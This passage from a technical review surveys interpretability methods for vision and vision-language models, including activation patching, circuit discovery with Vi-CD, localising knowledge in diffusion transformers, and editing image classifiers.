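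| Swapping | Gives way to another object or background | Stays the same if the researcher copies back the original pixels |

The original causal tracing method added noise to words, and *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds it to the entire image. But noise often fails to remove the information in an image. According to *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), pictures usually keep their meaning under heavy pixel noise, and blacking out image patches removes that meaning more effectively. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a request was safe given a picture. Adding noise to the vectors of an unsafe picture changed the verdict to "safe" in only 28 of 66 cases. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal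 Large Language Models* (2024) reports that standard causal tracing with noise found no important vectors, although a modified method found some.

Adding more noise doesn't reliably help either. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model, reports that performance didn't fall steadily as the noise increased.

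Noise can also distort estimates of where a model holds information. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the early and middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, but they don't call the noise results false. Their finding makes the sharp peak that Meng and colleagues reported less certain and is a reason to prefer natural-looking corruptions for pictures too.

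Masking has a similar problem, because black squares are rare in photographs. Setting values to zero inside a network can also mislead, by making their content seem more important than it is. Some encoders, including DINOv3, have register tokens, which are extra positions that correspond to no part of the picture. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) set these registers to zero in a small DINOv3, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. But accuracy stayed at about 62% when they filled the registers with average values, random values of the same mean and spread, or values from other pictures.

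The zeros themselves had evidently caused the damage, so testing only zeros would have led to the wrong conclusion about both DINOv3 and a DINOv2 with registers. The comparison is a little less convincing for DINOv3, because the natural replacements hardly changed the vectors of the image patches (their cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.998). In the DINOv2, the replacements changed these vectors more, to a similarity of about 0.95, and accuracy still moved by no more than half a point.

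Inpainting avoids leaving blank areas, but the editing program may change more than the object. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that theirs had done so, they kept the edited pixels only inside a slightly enlarged outline of the object and used the original pixels everywhere else. The two pictures then differed in a median of only 2.65% of their area.

Swapping one part of a picture is easiest when the picture is made from separate layers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They replace a water background with a land one and keep every pixel of the bird. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) pairs an image of a yellow banana with one of a blue banana.

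Without a text prompt, researchers can partly specify the relation they want to test by choosing how to change the image. Replacing a zebra with a horse tests what separates zebras from horses, whereas recoloring the zebra tests the effect of its color. This requires changing the pixels, but with a vision-language model the picture can stay the same. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows a model an object in an unusual color and changes only the instruction, so that the model relies on either the picture or its prior knowledge. Any difference between the two runs must come from the instruction. This comparison isn't possible with a pure vision model, because it takes no text instructions.

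### Where to patch

A language model may represent "The Space Needle" in a handful of tokens, while an object 100 pixels wide and high covers about 50 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels, some of them only partly. Wang and Lu count a patch as part of the region they want to replace if the region covers at least a quarter of it, while Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues count every patch that overlaps the region. Lepori and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing objects that fit the patch grid, which is possible only with artificial pictures.

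If the object is in a different place in each picture, the researcher has to copy both regions, one to insert the object in its new place and the other to remove it from the old one. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) handles this for pictures of dots by selecting the rows and columns that contain the dots in either picture.

The information may also have left the object's position before the researcher patches it. In Lepori and colleagues' CLIP models, attention from the object's image patches went almost entirely to the background after layer 6. They suggest that the processing had moved to background positions. If so, copying only the object's vectors in a late layer could have no effect, even though the network still used information about the object.

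In a vision-language model, some of the information can move to the word positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* copies vectors between the blue-banana and yellow-banana runs. For most of the models it describes in detail, copying just the vectors at image positions had almost the same effect as copying all of them, but for Qwen2-VL it had only 70% of the effect.

Copying more positions doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher replaces every vector at one layer, the rest of the network computes the same thing as in the clean run, so recovery is always 1 and can't be used to determine location. A useful check is to copy the same number of image patches from elsewhere in the picture, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did with three random sets. If these restore as much as the object's own patches, the effect isn't specific to the object.

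Researchers can also patch one component at all positions, so they don't need to outline anything. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) did this in the image encoders of vision-language models, using damaged photographs as the corrupted inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring the first fully connected part repaired most of the harm from blur. In Ovis2-4B, the most effective component was at the very end of the encoder. The most effective component in Qwen2.5-VL-3B also depended on the kind of damage, so results from blurred photographs may not hold for other corruptions.

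Patching can target even smaller units. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, and subspaces, which are sets of directions that combine many neurons. Lepori and colleagues used subspaces to change an object's color without changing its shape. They had to train a procedure to find the right directions, and critics warn that a flexible enough procedure can find directions the model doesn't ordinarily use.

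### What to measure

A classifier gives a score for each class. If the corrupted picture shows a horse instead of a zebra, a natural measure is the difference between the "zebra" and "horse" scores. If inpainting has left only grass, there may be no second class to compare, and the researcher can track the "zebra" score alone.

With a self-supervised encoder, the researcher has to add something that interprets the vector, and each addition has its own influence on the result.

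- **A probe** turns the vector into a label. The researcher has usually trained it on ordinary vectors, so its answers may be unreliable for the unusual vectors that patching can produce.
- **The distance to the clean vector** needs no labels. It shows how far the patched vector moved back towards the clean one, but not whether the movement concerns stripes, lighting or something else.
- **A caption encoder** compares the vector with written phrases, but the captions may have supplied the knowledge.
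- **An image decoder** is a network that turns vectors back into pictures. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses one to show what its changes to DINOv3's vectors do. The decoder has learned about pictures too, so if a grey banana comes out yellow, the decoder may have supplied the color.

Two reasonable measures of the same intervention can give very different estimates of how important a component is. When Parodi and colleagues set the registers of a DINOv2 model to zero, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 18.9 percentage points, but success at matching altered copies of the same picture by nearest neighbour fell by only 0.6. The vectors still identified individual pictures but no longer fitted the probe's boundaries between classes.

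### Vi-CD and the route to a class

The most complete use of patching on an image classifier so far is Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), from April 2026. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use it to search for the connections between components that a vision transformer needs to recognise one class. Earlier work on vision models had mostly looked for important neurons or features instead.

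1. For a class such as zebra, the researchers take 128 ImageNet photographs that the model classifies correctly. They pair each with a copy from an existing dataset, in which a program has cut out the animal and filled the gap with background.
2. They describe the model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and the fully connected parts. An edge runs from each node to every later one, because each component adds its output to a running sum from which all later components take their input.
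3. They test the edges one after another. For each edge, they replace what the earlier component sends to the later one with its value from the inpainted copy. If the class score hardly changes, they leave the replacement in place and the edge is out of the circuit.
4. They run the model with only the remaining edges carrying information from the original photographs, and measure how often it still gives the right class.

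Let $r_u(x)$ be the contribution of component $u$ for photograph $x$, and let $\tilde x$ be the inpainted copy. The input to a later component $v$ is then

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. To limit the number of tests, the method treats all the attention heads in a layer as having one shared input. A Base model with 12 layers of 12 heads then has about 2,000 edges.

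In a Base classifier trained on ImageNet, the circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with two faster methods from language-model research, which estimate the importance of edges from gradients instead of testing each one. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD also found small circuits in a version of CLIP, which scores classes by comparing the picture's vector with vectors for written class names.

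The accuracy figure covers only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that pushed every picture towards "zebra" would get a perfect score. Żukowska and colleagues partly addressed this problem by merging the circuits for two classes in CLIP and testing them on pictures of both. The merged circuits could distinguish the classes without more training.

When a circuit has 10% of the edges, the other 90% still carry everything the model computes from the inpainted copy, including the grass. The circuit has to carry only the difference that the zebra makes. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because it keeps connections that respond only to the background out of the circuit. But the experiments by Vilas and colleagues showed that typical surroundings can be part of what a classifier has learned about a class, and Vi-CD would miss that part.

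#### Overlap between classes

Similar classes have similar circuits. The researchers measured the overlap between circuits $A$ and $B$ as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In CLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi shared far more edges with the circuit for the Cardigan corgi than with the one for revolvers. The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles. The model seems to use the same routes for things that look alike or have similar meanings, as Wang, Liu and colleagues had found for paths of single neurons.

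Circuits for the same class also varied with the photographs used to find them. Across repeated searches, the overlap between circuits was 0.6–0.8, and 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the searches. Edges that started at attention heads were the least consistent.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with several partly different circuits able to do the same job. Some of the variation between circuits may come from the search instead. Removing one edge affects which edges seem necessary later, and the researchers acknowledge that small differences can build up as a result. The circuits did become more consistent as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128. In either case, a single circuit doesn't uniquely identify where the model handles zebras.

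#### Changing the output through a circuit

The researchers also tested whether they could use a circuit to control the model. CLIP can misclassify a picture if someone writes the name of another object on it. They found circuits for this effect by comparing pictures with and without the writing, then weakened the changes the writing caused along those circuits.

With large lettering, the share of pictures that CLIP classified as the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. The researchers chose the intervention's strength to cut successful attacks by 90%, so a drop of this size was expected. It is more impressive that accuracy on pictures without writing fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and that the same intervention on random edges reduced the attacks much less. The circuits therefore carry much of the writing's influence.

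### Present in the wrong place

In Huang and Chang's counting experiment, the count could be read in the last layers from the image patches that showed the shapes, but it had no effect there on the model's answer. A probe could read the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the class token between runs changed the answer only in the last layers.

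| Position | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the vector change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch with a shape | Early | Poorly | Yes, if it adds or removes a shape |
| Image patch with a shape | Middle | Poorly at first, then better | Yes, even if the same shape is already there |
| Image patch with a shape | Last | Over 90% | No |
| Class token | Middle | Over 90% | No |
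| Class token | Last | Yes, the model's own output depends on it | Yes |

A copied class token has little effect in the middle layers. Huang and Chang suggest that this is because attention is still adding information to it from the patches of the image being processed. In their explanation, this transfer is over by the last layers, so the class token alone determines the answer.

If this is right, calling the count in the middle-layer class token "unused" is too strong, because the model may use it together with the image patches. Patching one position tests whether that position can change the answer by itself, so a failure may mean only that other positions outweigh it. Copying the class token and the image patches together, then leaving each out in turn, would help distinguish a count that is unused from one that is outweighed.

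The shapes' vectors also don't seem to contain the full total. In one test, the clean picture had three shapes and the corrupted one had only a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vector in the middle layers raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. With four shapes, copying the rectangle together with one square briefly raised the answer to three, but the effect disappeared later in the network. The vectors may hold something like "there are other shapes here" instead of an exact number.

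The study is small. It used one model with 12 layers and 32 × 32 image patches, fine-tuned on 750 artificial pictures of squares and rectangles that each filled whole patches. Huang and Chang checked the pattern on 20 pairs of pictures. The study is good evidence that a probe and an intervention can disagree, but the layers at which they disagree may differ in a model that processes photographs.

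Parodi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in models trained at a much larger scale, so it isn't limited to toy pictures. Probes could decode a picture's ImageNet class from individual registers, but replacing the registers with those from another picture didn't reduce accuracy.

### Cues that persist after removal

Wang and Lu's study from November 2026 follows one visual cue through a classifier. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures are on water, so a classifier learns to use the background. The researchers run the classifier on the original picture and on a copy with the other kind of background. At each layer in turn, they overwrite the background's vectors in the original run with those from the copy. If $z$ is the score of the originally predicted class, the share of the background's effect that this removes is

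$$W_l = \frac{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{patched at layer } l}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{copy}}}$$

This is the recovery formula applied in the other direction. A value near 1 means that replacing the background inside the network lowers the score about as much as replacing it in the picture. The fraction becomes unstable when the background barely affects the score, so the researchers drop pairs in which changing it lowers the score by less than 0.5.

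Wang and Lu also measure what share of the total difference between the two runs remains at the background's own positions. In 80–89% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, this share fell before $W_l$ did. So at first, information about the water spreads to other positions, but the researcher can still cancel its effect from the original ones. Later this stops working, a change they call "lock-in" and define as $W_l$ staying at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. Lock-in occurred in 86–93% of pairs, typically 57–66% of the way through the network.

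The researchers remove the cue inside the network, only from its original positions, after other positions have already received information about it. The picture itself never changes while the classifier processes it, so the paper's title, which states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", could give the wrong impression.

Some lock-in is also inevitable in a vision transformer. The output head takes only the class token as input, and Wang and Lu never replace that token, so changing the image patches after the last layer cannot affect the answer. The useful finding is how early such changes stop having an effect. The ResNet-50 result is harder to dismiss, because the network has no class token and its output depends on an average over all positions. Lock-in still occurred in 91% of its Waterbirds pairs.

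Wang and Lu trained a small network to choose a layer before lock-in for each picture and rebuild the background's vectors there without the cue. Averaged over the two designs, accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds pictures rose from 75.8% to 93.8%. Using the single best layer for every picture gave 91.4%, so most of the gain came from removing the cue at a good depth, and adapting the depth to each picture added a little more.

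The study gives reason to be cautious about negative results in localisation. For example, a researcher who patches the background at layer 10 of 12 and finds no effect can't conclude that the classifier ignores backgrounds.

### Where information travels and where knowledge is stored

Patching shows where information about a particular picture affects the output, which may not be where the network stores what it learned. In the zebra example, the stripes are visible in the clean picture. Copying vectors from that run restores information about the stripes, and a high recovery shows that this information passes through the copied positions. The weights that connect stripes with "zebra" may be in earlier layers, later layers or the output head.

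Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues study requests such as "Can I cross now?", where the answer depends on the color of a traffic light. In their vision-language models, the information that determines the answer is first at the edited part of the picture, then in the text that follows the picture, and finally at the last token. The rule that red means stop isn't in the picture, and tracing this path doesn't show which weights contain it.

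Language-model research has the same gap, which is why Meng and colleagues also edited the weights, but the prompts in that research don't contain the answer. Vi-CD, the counting experiment and the study of backgrounds all use pictures that show the answer, so they fail the first test for stored knowledge.

A patching test of stored knowledge would need pictures that leave out the answer. The usual colors of fruit are good facts to test. For example, to find where an encoder stores the fact that lemons are yellow, if it does, a researcher would need pictures of lemons that don't show their color.

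1. **Both pictures must hide the color.** The clean picture could be a greyscale lemon and the corrupted one a greyscale lime, with the same mix of dark and light. The kind of fruit then differs, but neither picture shows yellow or green.
2. **The measure must not supply the fact.** A probe trained only on plain colored squares couldn't learn the color of lemons from its labels. If it gave "yellow" for the grey lemon, the link would have to come from the encoder. A failure would be less informative, because the encoder might represent an expected color differently from a visible one. The researcher could also use a network that colors greyscale pictures, which needs no probe.
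3. **The patch must separate the color from the fruit.** Copying the lemon's whole vector into the lime run would carry over everything about the lemon. The researcher should instead copy what single components add, and look for one that changes the predicted color to yellow while a second probe still identifies a lime. Ideally, "lemon" would be readable before that component and "yellow" only after it.
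4. **The researcher must also change the weights.** One way is to train two copies of a network from the same starting point, one on ordinary photographs and the other on the same photographs with every lemon recolored blue. The researcher would then move the candidate component's weights from the second network into the first. If grey lemons now came out blue while other fruit kept their colors, those weights would hold at least part of the link.

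For the last step, the researcher also needs to swap other components of the same size for comparison, because the two networks may have diverged in training and almost any swap could disturb the colors. A single swap may not be enough. If lemons become blue only when the researcher moves the weights of several layers together, the fact is spread across those layers, much as facts about towers and cities seem to be in GPT-2 XL.

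## Has the missing prompt held back the search for stored knowledge?

Finding where an image encoder stores the color of lemons would take many careful steps. With a language model, a researcher can start by typing "Lemons are usually ___". This difference could explain why the search for stored knowledge has been slower in vision models.

If the missing prompt has held back the search for stored knowledge, the search should go faster in models that take both images and prompts, and it should have been slow in image models from the beginning. The first prediction largely holds, but the second is wrong, so the missing prompt can be only part of the explanation.

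### How far behind is vision?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues wrote in *Prisma* (April 2025) that this work had "lagged behind" in vision. Developers of an earlier version of their software had said much the same in 2024 about every kind of data other than language. The organisers of a 2025 workshop on the subject also called it underused in computer vision.

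*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, reports that the vast majority of research in this field had covered only three families of models: convolutional image models, BERT-like language models and GPT-like language models. So researchers had not neglected image models in general. But the review lists vision transformers among the newer designs, and it was still unclear how well existing methods and findings would carry over to these.

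The gap has narrowed since then. Prisma is a free toolkit that gives researchers a single interface for reading and changing the internal values of more than 75 vision and video transformers. It includes over 80 trained sparse autoencoders. Vi-CD, which searches for class circuits, followed in 2026.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (October 2026) edited 20 features that carry an image patch's position in a supervised classifier. Replacing them with features from a different position lowered accuracy by 24.8 percentage points more than replacing them with features from the same position in another picture. This comparison is about as well controlled as one between two prompts that differ in one word, because every image patch has a known position. But the test couldn't measure accuracy for DINO, which has no classifier.

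### Image generators that take prompts

A text-to-image model turns random noise into a picture in many steps, guided by a written prompt. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), Zarei, Basu and colleagues looked for six kinds of knowledge in three such models: artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. Of their 1,279 targets, 1,108 were artists' styles, and the rest included Batman, Albert Einstein and the Eiffel Tower.

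1. The researchers write prompts that name the target, such as "the Batman walking through a desert", and neutral versions, such as "a character walking through a desert".
2. While the model generates a picture, they measure how strongly the target's words affect it in each layer. The effect of word $j$ on image position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2$$

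where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to the word in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the information the head takes from the word, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. They average this over positions, prompts and random starting points.

3. They pick the $K$ layers with the highest averages and give only those layers the neutral prompt. If Batman disappears from the picture, the chosen layers mattered.

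In PixArt-α, which has 28 layers, changing the prompt in four of them was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight layers, and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, which has 57 layers, the same method removed characters, places and celebrities more easily than animals.

The 80% figure depends on where the researchers set the cut-off for recognising a style. In a separate test with six layers, the average style score fell only from 0.848 to 0.778. Trying every run of six neighbouring layers found one that lowered it slightly further, to 0.767, but took about 28 times as long. The method is therefore a good shortcut, though it doesn't always find the most important layers.

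The measure is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It tracks how words influence the picture, so it shows the layers in which the name "Van Gogh" has the most influence. The weights that turn this influence into thick, swirling brushstrokes may be in other layers.

Even so, the prompt let researchers search for over a thousand named targets with the same procedure. Zarei and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024 that looked for such knowledge in an older type of image generator. In pure vision models, researchers have located information about categories, parts and motion, but it is still unclear whether an encoder stores the color of a banana.

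### The blue strawberry

Vision-language models allow a closer comparison, because researchers have tested them with pictures much like those used on pure encoders. Visual-Counterfact, a dataset from 2025, contains pictures of everyday objects in unusual colors, so that the color in the picture conflicts with the one a model learned in training.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* shows five models a blue strawberry and asks either what color this strawberry is or what color strawberries usually are. When asked for the usual color, the models gave it in only 18–56% of cases if the picture contradicted it. They were right at least 86% of the time when the picture showed the usual color or the question was about the picture.

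The researchers then took the cases in which a model answered both questions correctly. At the last position of the prompt, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with one question into the run with the other. Only 2.5–4.8% of the heads had a strong effect. Zeroing the heads that promoted the switch changed 68–96% of the answers from memory, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers from sight.

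Zeroing part of a network can damage it for reasons unrelated to the content removed, as Parodi and colleagues found with registers. That probably doesn't explain this result, because the models could still report what they saw. The heads also weren't specific to color. When the researchers repeated the search on other odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, they found 66 of the same 74 heads. Removing the heads found in this second search had a weaker effect, changing 38–59% of answers from memory.

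*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* keeps the question the same and changes the picture. Copying one layer's vectors at every position from a run with a normally colored object switched 60–84% of answers from the visible color to the object's usual color, but copying only the vector at the last position switched 0–1%. The paper concludes that the last-token method used on language models fails in vision-language models.

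That conclusion is probably too broad. In one check, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also changed the image, and copying at the last position still identified largely the same heads. That paper searched all the layers, whereas the other study patched one layer chosen for each model, perhaps before information about the image had reached the last position.

These experiments are the best evidence that the prompt matters. Chen and colleagues tested image encoders on the same kind of recolored pictures, but showed only that a probe can predict an object's usual color. In a model that could take a question, researchers traced the recall of that color to a few dozen heads at most and showed that the answer depends on them.

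But those heads are in the language model, which may have learned from text that strawberries are red. The prompt helped researchers find knowledge outside the vision model. The image encoder may also store this knowledge, but neither study searched for it there.

### Image models came first

The history of the field is harder to reconcile with the missing-prompt explanation. Olah and colleagues described the car circuit in 2020, two years before Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for facts. Sharkey and colleagues list studies of single units going back to 2009, many of them on image networks. Researchers had also noticed that one unit in an image network can respond to several unrelated things, a problem that later became central to work on language models.

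Even the formula that ROME uses to edit facts in language models comes from vision. In 2020, David Bau, who later helped develop ROME, and others changed a learned rule inside an image generator that takes random numbers as input instead of a prompt. Their change to the weights has the same form as ROME's. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2020 method.

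Vision research therefore had an early lead and lost it. Image models had no text prompts in either period, so the missing prompt can't by itself explain the change.

The explanation may still be right about facts. A researcher studying a car detector can use a photograph of a car as the question and the detector's response as the answer. That works for categories and parts because the picture shows them. It doesn't work for the usual color of a banana shown in grey or the year a tower was built, and these are closer to the facts that researchers began tracing in language models in 2021 and 2022. Researchers had turned to a kind of knowledge for which prompts are much more useful.

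### Other possible causes

Joseph and colleagues attribute part of the lag to a lack of software and trained weights. Language-model researchers could use shared toolkits to save and replace internal values, while vision researchers often had to write their own. This must have slowed vision research, but the lack of tools may partly result from the missing prompt. If experiments on facts are harder to design for vision models, fewer researchers will attempt them or build tools for them.

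Yang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) that images also differ from text in being continuous and repetitive. Yet CLIP's internal vectors seem harder to divide into a few simple features than a language model's. Joseph and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders need about 500 active features for one CLIP image patch, compared with 12–74 for one token in GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that CLIP divides the whole picture into only about 50 patches, so each patch has a lot to represent.

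However, continuous inputs can't be a complete obstacle, because text-to-image models also process continuous images. Unlike with pure vision models, researchers can change the text and keep everything else the same.

The direction of attention also matters. In a GPT-style model, each token can only receive information from earlier ones, so information about a subject naturally collects at the subject's last token. A vision transformer has no equivalent position, because its attention runs in every direction. But BERT's attention also runs in both directions, and Dai and colleagues still used prompts to search it for facts.

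Vision also lacks a standard collection of facts. Meng and colleagues could work with thousands of facts, but Zarei and colleagues had to build their own collection. Visual-Counterfact shows how much a shared dataset can help. Two patching studies used it within about a year of its publication, though both were on models that take prompts.

Researchers also disagree about what to look for. Fact triples give people working on language models a common target. In vision, one group looks for class circuits, another for parts and a third for memories of single photographs. Sharkey and colleagues report that the whole field lacks agreement on its goals and on how to measure success, so the problem isn't limited to vision. It may still be worse in vision, because researchers haven't agreed on what a visual fact is.

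The last possible cause is that researchers and money moved to language models. By 2021, Olah was working on circuits in language transformers. Sharkey and colleagues write that private companies strongly influence the field, and those companies' best-known products were increasingly language models. This shift fits the timing better than the missing prompt does. But neither Sharkey and colleagues nor Joseph and colleagues give figures for staff or funding by type of model, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

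Comparing image classifiers with self-supervised encoders removes some of these differences. Both take the same pictures, often have the same design and can be studied with the same tools. Unlike the encoders, classifiers give a readable answer, and most of the causal work on categories has used them or CLIP, which can score written class names. This suggests that the lack of a readable answer is also an obstacle, separate from the lack of a question.

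The missing prompt therefore probably explains much of the lag on facts that a picture doesn't show. It explains less of the lag on categories and parts, which seems better explained by researchers shifting their interest to language models.

### Editing vision models

Editing is a second measure of progress, because a researcher who knows where a model stores something should be able to change it there. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the usual method for language models still relies on a fact triple, a prompt and the subject's last token.

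According to *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026), researchers write edits into "located layers" in language models, while in vision models they have rewritten rules at "a chosen layer".

Shibani Santurkar and others made the first edits to image classifiers in 2021. To make a classifier recognise cars with wooden wheels, someone had to know what the new feature was, where it appeared in the picture and which familiar concept it should count as. Yang, Huang and colleagues tried to do without this information by developing what they describe as the first editing method of its kind for vision transformers. They used it to correct mistakes such as calling a volleyball a basketball.

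They judge an edit to one misclassified photograph by three standards:

- **Reliability:** the model now classifies that photograph correctly.
- **Generalisation:** it also classifies similar photographs correctly, such as other volleyballs that it used to get wrong.
- **Locality:** its answers for unrelated pictures stay the same.

To choose which weights to change, they first retrained different groups of three neighbouring layers on 100 such mistakes. In a 12-layer model, changing the fully connected parts of layers 8–10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality. Changing attention layers did more damage to unrelated answers.

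They then trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose weights within those three layers for each mistake. Its training needed many examples of mistakes, so they made artificial ones by pasting a piece of one photograph onto another. The hypernetwork learned to choose weights whose adjustment would bring back the model's original prediction, with a penalty for choosing too many. If $\phi$ stands for the old weights, the edited weights are

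$$\phi^\star = \phi + \bar m \odot \Delta\phi$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the change from training on the one misclassified photograph, and $\bar m$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps the change for chosen weights and cancels it for the rest.

The test set contained 2,354 natural photographs and 1,952 computer-generated images, many of which the model had misclassified. The researchers tested locality on 2,071 other pictures that the model had classified with low confidence, because an edit is most likely to change those answers. Nearly every method they compared could correct a single mistake almost every time. Correcting similar mistakes without changing unrelated answers was much harder, and the hypernetwork balanced these two goals best.

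ROME did poorly in this comparison, but the test may have been unfair. The researchers applied ROME to the last layer, although their own search had favored layers 8–10. A photograph also has no subject token to identify which vector ROME should use as the key.

Going by dates, vision isn't very far behind language on editing. ROME appeared three years after GPT-2, and this method four years after the vision transformer. The comparison is crude, and the two methods change different things. ROME replaces a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, while the vision method corrects the label of an object visible in the picture.

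Later work has mostly continued in this direction. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, calculate how fine-tuning moved the average vector for a class, then train some of the weights to reverse that movement. On satellite images, accuracy on the class they wanted to remove fell from 99.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. *X-Edit* (2026) corrects medical image classifiers and uses a set of reference images to limit side effects.

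Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) repair classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a small pattern that makes a classifier label a lizard as a fish. Earlier methods for editing image classifiers usually changed the last feature layer, but the best layer to change varied from case to case. The researchers choose the layer by comparing each corrupted picture with a clean copy, and a single clean copy can be enough.

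One paper states that methods for locating layers in language models can't work on image classifiers because they depend on analysing tokens. This supports the missing-prompt explanation, but the claim is too strong. The paper's own pairs of corrupted and clean pictures partly serve the purpose of a pair of prompts in a language model, and Vi-CD and other patching experiments have adapted such methods to images.

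### Why an edit doesn't reveal where knowledge was stored

As in language models, changing the weights can alter an answer without changing the knowledge behind it. If someone swaps the rows for "volleyball" and "basketball" in a classifier's output matrix, the classifier will mix up the two names, but everything it learned about how the balls look is still in the earlier layers.

Yang, Huang and colleagues' own check shows that a successful edit can be weak evidence of where knowledge is stored. They replaced the weights the hypernetwork chose with random weights from the same three layers. Editing the random weights worked about as well as a standard method that discourages large changes. It was clearly worse than editing the hypernetwork's choices only when the edit involved less than 1.65% of the model's weights. Success with larger edits is therefore little evidence that the chosen weights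 were special. The hypernetwork did tend to choose the same weights for similar mistakes, but this shows only which weights are useful for correcting them.

There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Kim and Do prove that, for small edits to a few layers of a large encoder, infinitely many weight changes can produce the same shift in a class's vectors. This is because the layers have millions of weights, while a vector they produce may have only 768 numbers.

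The best layer for changing an answer can even be far from the layer where researchers see that answer emerge. In the banana experiments with InternVL2, one of the vision-language models, the visible color overtook the remembered one at about layer 26 of 32 in some cases. Adjusting the vectors at layer 26 improved accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, while adjusting them at layer 3 improved it by up to 3.8. These adjustments changed representations rather than weights, but editing weights raises the same problem, because an early change can affect everything that comes after it, whether or not the early layers stored the knowledge.
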